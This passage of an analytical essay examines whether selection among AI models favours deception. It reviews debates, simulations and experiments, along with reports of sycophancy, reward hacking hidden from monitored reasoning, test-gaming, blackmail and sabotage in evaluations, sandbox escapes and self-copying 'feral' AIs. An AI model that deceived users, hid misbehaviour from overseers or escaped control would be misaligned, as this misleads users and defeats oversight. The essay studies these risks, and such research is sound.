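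That is a good answer to the concern about selfishness, since few users want a selfish AI. It works less well for deception, because users with very different aims can all be misled about how well an AI serves them. Variety among users still helps somewhat, since a trick that fools one group may not fool another.

Some users will want AIs that deceive. Müller and colleagues point out that a company may select AIs for docility while others later select them for holding attention or evading filters. Boudry accepts this but blames the people doing the selecting, much as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. He is right that this isn't blind selection, but an AI bred to evade a filter spreads because it deceives the filter's operators. Deception can therefore become common among fully domesticated AIs, even if their owners keep full control of them.

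Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AIs can judge them only by their behavior, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. If an AI fails disastrously once in a million uses, 10,000 independent trials have only a 1% chance of revealing it. Boudry agrees in *What Does AI Want?* that this is a risk, but notes that breeders have always judged animals this way. The comparison holds for accidental failures, but not for an AI that rarely fails in tests because it recognizes that it is being tested.

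### Whether AIs have a stake in deceiving

The two sides also disagree about what counts as deception. Müller and colleagues wrote that AIs already show deceptive skill and that their hidden triggers survive ordinary safety measures. Boudry thinks it is premature to infer deception from this, because language models learn from human writing and will produce deceptive text when a story requires it. He says a Darwinian account needs deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and he thinks the opposite is happening because developers retrain models that appear to deceive. Müller and colleagues reply that it matters little whether deception evolved or came from training, because either kind gives AIs leverage over people.

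Boudry says that in biology, a deceiver gains something from the deception. A moth doesn't know that its wing patterns are misleading, but the genes for those patterns become more common if the deception works. He claims that a language model in use gains nothing comparable, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

This is hard to reconcile with his point about retraining. If developers retrain the models they catch, what a model passes on to later versions depends on whether they catch it. The individual model may gain nothing, but the individual moth need not gain anything either, because in both cases it is the spread of the trait that matters. Boudry also cites a claim that newer models score better on alignment tests as evidence that developers are winning, but scores would improve whether the models were honest or had learned to pass the tests.

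Boudry is nonetheless right to demand evidence across generations. A deceptive answer from a single model doesn't show that selection favors deception, whether we call the answer real deception or an imitation.

### Feral AIs

Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that blind selection among AIs would be dangerous, because AIs competing to copy themselves without human supervision could come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. But they add that AIs intelligent enough to plan their own evolution might escape human control without coming under blind selection, because they would choose their successors by their own criteria.

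Both sides also expect feral AIs to be hard to eliminate. Antibiotics kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply, and Müller and colleagues argue that any imperfect attempt to control evolving AIs would similarly select for those that evade it. Boudry accepts this and thinks AIs will probably go feral at some point, through accident or malice. He supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves.

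Boudry and Müller and colleagues disagree about how bad feral AIs would be and how soon they might appear. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe, and he would use domesticated AIs to hunt feral ones. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to do so. They acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability, but say that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

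The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents produce modified versions of themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward an ecosystem, while Boudry sees it as ordinary breeding, because an agent's chance of producing offspring depends mainly on its scores in coding tests that people chose. In a comment on the later essay, a reader objected that agents built on OpenAI's models had broken out of a sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That was a failure of containment, but by Boudry and Friederich's criterion, the agents would have gone feral only if they had also begun to copy themselves outside human control.

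Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, propose a way to settle such cases. They would check five things about an AI system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, whether it has ways to vary, what rewards or pressures select among the variants, and how much access it has to the outside world. They note that deception becomes more serious if deceptive variants can persist and spread from one deployment to another. They also propose that developers of high-impact systems record each system's descent, including its instructions, memory, tools and later modifications. With these records and tests for deception at each stage, researchers could see whether deceptive variants were leaving more descendants than honest ones.

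## What experiments and simulations show

Researchers have tested only parts of Hendrycks's argument. One simulation copies models according to their test scores, but the models gain nothing from hidden harm. Two experiments reward language models for winning over an audience, and the models mostly deceive more as they learn. But these experiments follow individual models and don't copy the successful ones. AI companies have also described what happened when they trained real models and chose between them.

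### Copying models by test score

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) models a population of AIs under selection. Each AI holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has an alignment signal, which is how much it contributes to the AI's score on an alignment test, and a value, which is how much good it does in the world. A belief is deceptive if its signal is positive and its value is negative. AIs with higher test scores are more likely to leave copies in the next generation, and in the simplest version of the model the copies are exact.

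Eicher varied the correlation between signal and value, which represents how well the test measures what matters. On average over 50 runs, 34.7% of the final population's beliefs were deceptive when the correlation was zero, and none were deceptive when it was perfect. These are shares of beliefs, so they don't mean that a third of the AIs were deceptive.

Much of this difference existed before any selection. If ρ is the correlation, the expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is:

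R = 1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

The starting share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when ρ is 0. When ρ is 1, arcsin(ρ) is π/2 and the share is zero, so the perfect test had no deceptive beliefs to remove. With the useless test, selection raised the share from 25% to about 35% by removing beliefs that looked bad. Beliefs that looked good and did good must have gained about as much, since nothing in the simulation favors either kind when the correlation is zero. The mix of good and bad among the remaining beliefs therefore stayed the same, and the AIs' average value ended at −0.03, close to where it started.

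In this simulation, a belief's value affects copying only through its correlation with the signal, so hidden harm gives a belief no advantage. The simulation can show deceptive beliefs surviving a test, but not whether deception does better than honesty.

Stronger selection hardly changed the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 19.0% and 21.4% at every strength Eicher tried. It mainly made the population reach that share faster. When AIs are copied exactly, selection can only choose among the variants present at the start, so it has no further effect once one of them has replaced the rest.

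In a later version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters: benign beliefs, neutral ones, and deceptive ones that look as good as the benign ones but do harm. When 10% of the beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 31.8%, which Eicher calls troubling. The 31.8% counts every belief with a positive signal and a negative value, whichever cluster it came from, so the two figures don't show that deception tripled.

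This makes a large difference because the clusters overlap. Suppose each cluster has a standard deviation of 1 on both measures, the measures are uncorrelated within each cluster, and the benign and neutral clusters each supply 45% of the beliefs. Then 26% of all beliefs count as deceptive before selection begins, and the rise to 31.8% is modest.

Exact copying is also unrealistic, since developers change each new version of a model. When Eicher let successors swap some of their beliefs for random new ones, the average test score under the strongest selection rose from 0.70 to 0.96. With these new variants, stronger selection produced AIs that were better at the test but slightly worse for the world, with their average value falling from −0.058 under the weakest selection to −0.083 under the strongest. The drop is small, but this result supports Hendrycks's concern about intense selection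 better than anything in the simpler versions.

Finally, Eicher let the testers adjust their tests. Used alone, tests that adapted to target common deceptive beliefs lowered the AIs' value by 0.06. Steadily improving the correlation between signal and value cut the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points, but also lowered test scores. Combining both measures with mutation cut the deceptive share by 8.7 points and raised the AIs' value without a significant loss in test scores.

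Eicher concludes that no single measure is enough. That may be right, but no simulation run used only two of the three measures, so the adaptive tests may have added little. The simulation also assumes that testers get better at recognizing harmful beliefs, which is the hard part of the problem.

### Competing for an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what language models learn when an audience chooses between their messages. They had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They told the models to be truthful. Another model, GPT-4o mini, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who picked the message they preferred. El and Zou then trained the writing models on the winning messages. In a second method, they also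 trained the writing models to predict what the audience thought of each message.

The abstract reports that sales rose 6.3% with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, votes rose 4.9% with 22.3% more disinformation, and engagement rose 7.5% with 188.6% more disinformation. The sales and election figures combine results from different models or training methods. The table below shows each model's results separately, all from the second training method. The gain is how far a trained model's win rate against its untrained version exceeded 50%, and the last two columns give the share of messages that misrepresented the product or contained disinformation.

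| Task and model | Gain in win rate (percentage points) | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, but the rates stayed low. The 188.6% increase was from 1.7% to 4.8%. Llama's posts became more popular even though they contained less disinformation. Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive but sold hardly any better.

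These exceptions matter because the study doesn't show that the false messages won by being false. In one example, a trained model said a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description never mentioned. Buyers may like concrete details. A model that learns to supply them will make some up when it has none, even if true details would have sold just as well. In that case, a seller could remove the false claims without losing customers.

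The simulated audience's preferences seem to have matched those of real buyers fairly well in at least one task. El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, and people preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

The experiment tests how a single model learns under reward. The audience chooses among messages, and training makes the model write more like the chosen ones. This supports the first step of Hendrycks's argument, that rewarding AIs for what people can observe may teach them to mislead. The experiment doesn't include a population of AIs, but selection among AIs might have a similar effect. For example, a shop that chose its AI by sales would pick the trained Llama over the untrained one, and would get a few more false claims as a result.

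In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which in biology means one that rare alternatives cannot displace once it is common. They had six language models compete for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder can meet the budget but needs 21 days, and the second can meet the deadline but charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly claim to meet both terms.

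GPT-4o played the client, who saw only what the bidders said, and also an auditor, who compared their statements with their true abilities. After a session, one bidder reflected on the result and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after the rewrite, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The other five models also won more often and deceived more.

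Before they revised anything, the bidders already said something false in 84% to 94% of sessions, depending on the model. The experiment therefore shows deceptive agents lying in more of their turns, not honest agents becoming dishonest.

The jump in win rates is also hard to interpret. The starting figures come from sessions in which each bidder made one proposal and the client rarely picked either, so the two bidders' win rates add up to only 4% to 12%. When bidders debated over several turns, their win rates added up to 100%, and GPT-5 won 16% to 18% of its debates as first bidder without any revision. The revision procedure uses five-turn sessions, so the longer format may explain part of the improvement. The deception figures also look inconsistent. If a bidder speaks only once, the share of deceptive turns should equal the share of deceptive sessions, but for GPT-5 they are 64% and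 94%.

In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, Ying and colleagues also gave some bidders guidance for the revision. They told one group not to lie, because getting caught would ruin its reputation, and encouraged another to deceive. Gemini won every session with the honesty guidance. When the bidders moved to nine new scenarios, Qwen won all of them with deception guidance and 67% with honesty guidance. The researchers infer that deception transfers better to new situations.

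But the bidders with honesty guidance still deceived in about 40% of turns. Gemini and Kimi made more false claims per session with guidance than bidders without it, at 5.3 to 5.4 compared with about 3.7. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher counts as the extra rhetorical effort that honesty requires, although their measure counts deceptive claims. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how an honest bidder would do.

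Agents in these contests also face no penalty for lying. The client never finds out whether the winner could do the work, so even a small advantage makes deception worthwhile. A real client would find out when the website wasn't delivered on time. Despite the evolutionary language, each agent revises its instructions only once and no other agent inherits them, so this too is learning under reward.

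### What AI companies have seen

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is closer to selection, because the company was choosing between versions of a real product. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model on April 25 that made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

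The update did well in OpenAI's usual pre-release evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers thought its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the small group of users who tried it liked it.

User approval therefore favored the sycophantic model twice, first as a reward in training and then as a reason to choose it over the previous version. Hendrycks would predict this, at least where flattery gives users a false picture of themselves or their plans. The selection then reversed when OpenAI began restoring the old version on April 28, three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so many people could have noticed the change.

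Boudry and Friederich could fairly call this successful domestication, since OpenAI disliked the result and went back to an earlier version. But the sycophancy was blatant, and a milder form might have passed the same evaluations, pleased the same users and stayed in the model. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about deception block a release, which should catch more such cases.

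Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and made its misbehavior harder to see. The misbehavior was reward hacking, in which a model takes shortcuts that earn its reward without doing the task as intended. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

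If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent hacks rose from 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure probably made it mention them less often.

Hendrycks argued that training can't remove behavior that nobody sees, and in this experiment hidden misbehavior grew. But it grew within a single small training run that was not part of any production model, without any selection among AIs. The growth belongs to the second term of the Price equation, like the flawed retraining in the worked example. If hidden shortcuts make a model look better than its rivals, such training could produce the models that hide misbehavior, which selection then favors.

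Anthropic has evidence that training against a test can improve the score without improving much else, and that developers can do better. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the company's model Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to 3%, and with more such examples it fell to about 1%.

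However, training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that it can make misalignment harder to detect without making it much rarer. This can happen even if Claude hides nothing, because it may have learned only a narrow lesson, but the test score is misleadingly good either way. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

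Other training generalized further. In one dataset, the user, rather than Claude, faces an ethical dilemma, and Claude gives thoughtful advice. Training on this dataset matched the best results on the original test with one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment of its behavior. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These gains lasted through later training.

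These results count against the idea that selection must carry a bad trait from one version to the next. Anthropic found that a model had learned the wrong lesson and changed how it trained later models, as Boudry and Friederich expect breeders to do. But the evidence that this change worked still comes from tests, and recent models often detect signs that they are being tested. Eicher attributes this development to the advantage of appearing aligned.

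The trend across generations may also be favorable. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is evidence against a steady rise in deception only to the extent that testers can recognize cheating a model doesn't mention. Google's model also talked less about its shortcuts while taking more of them.
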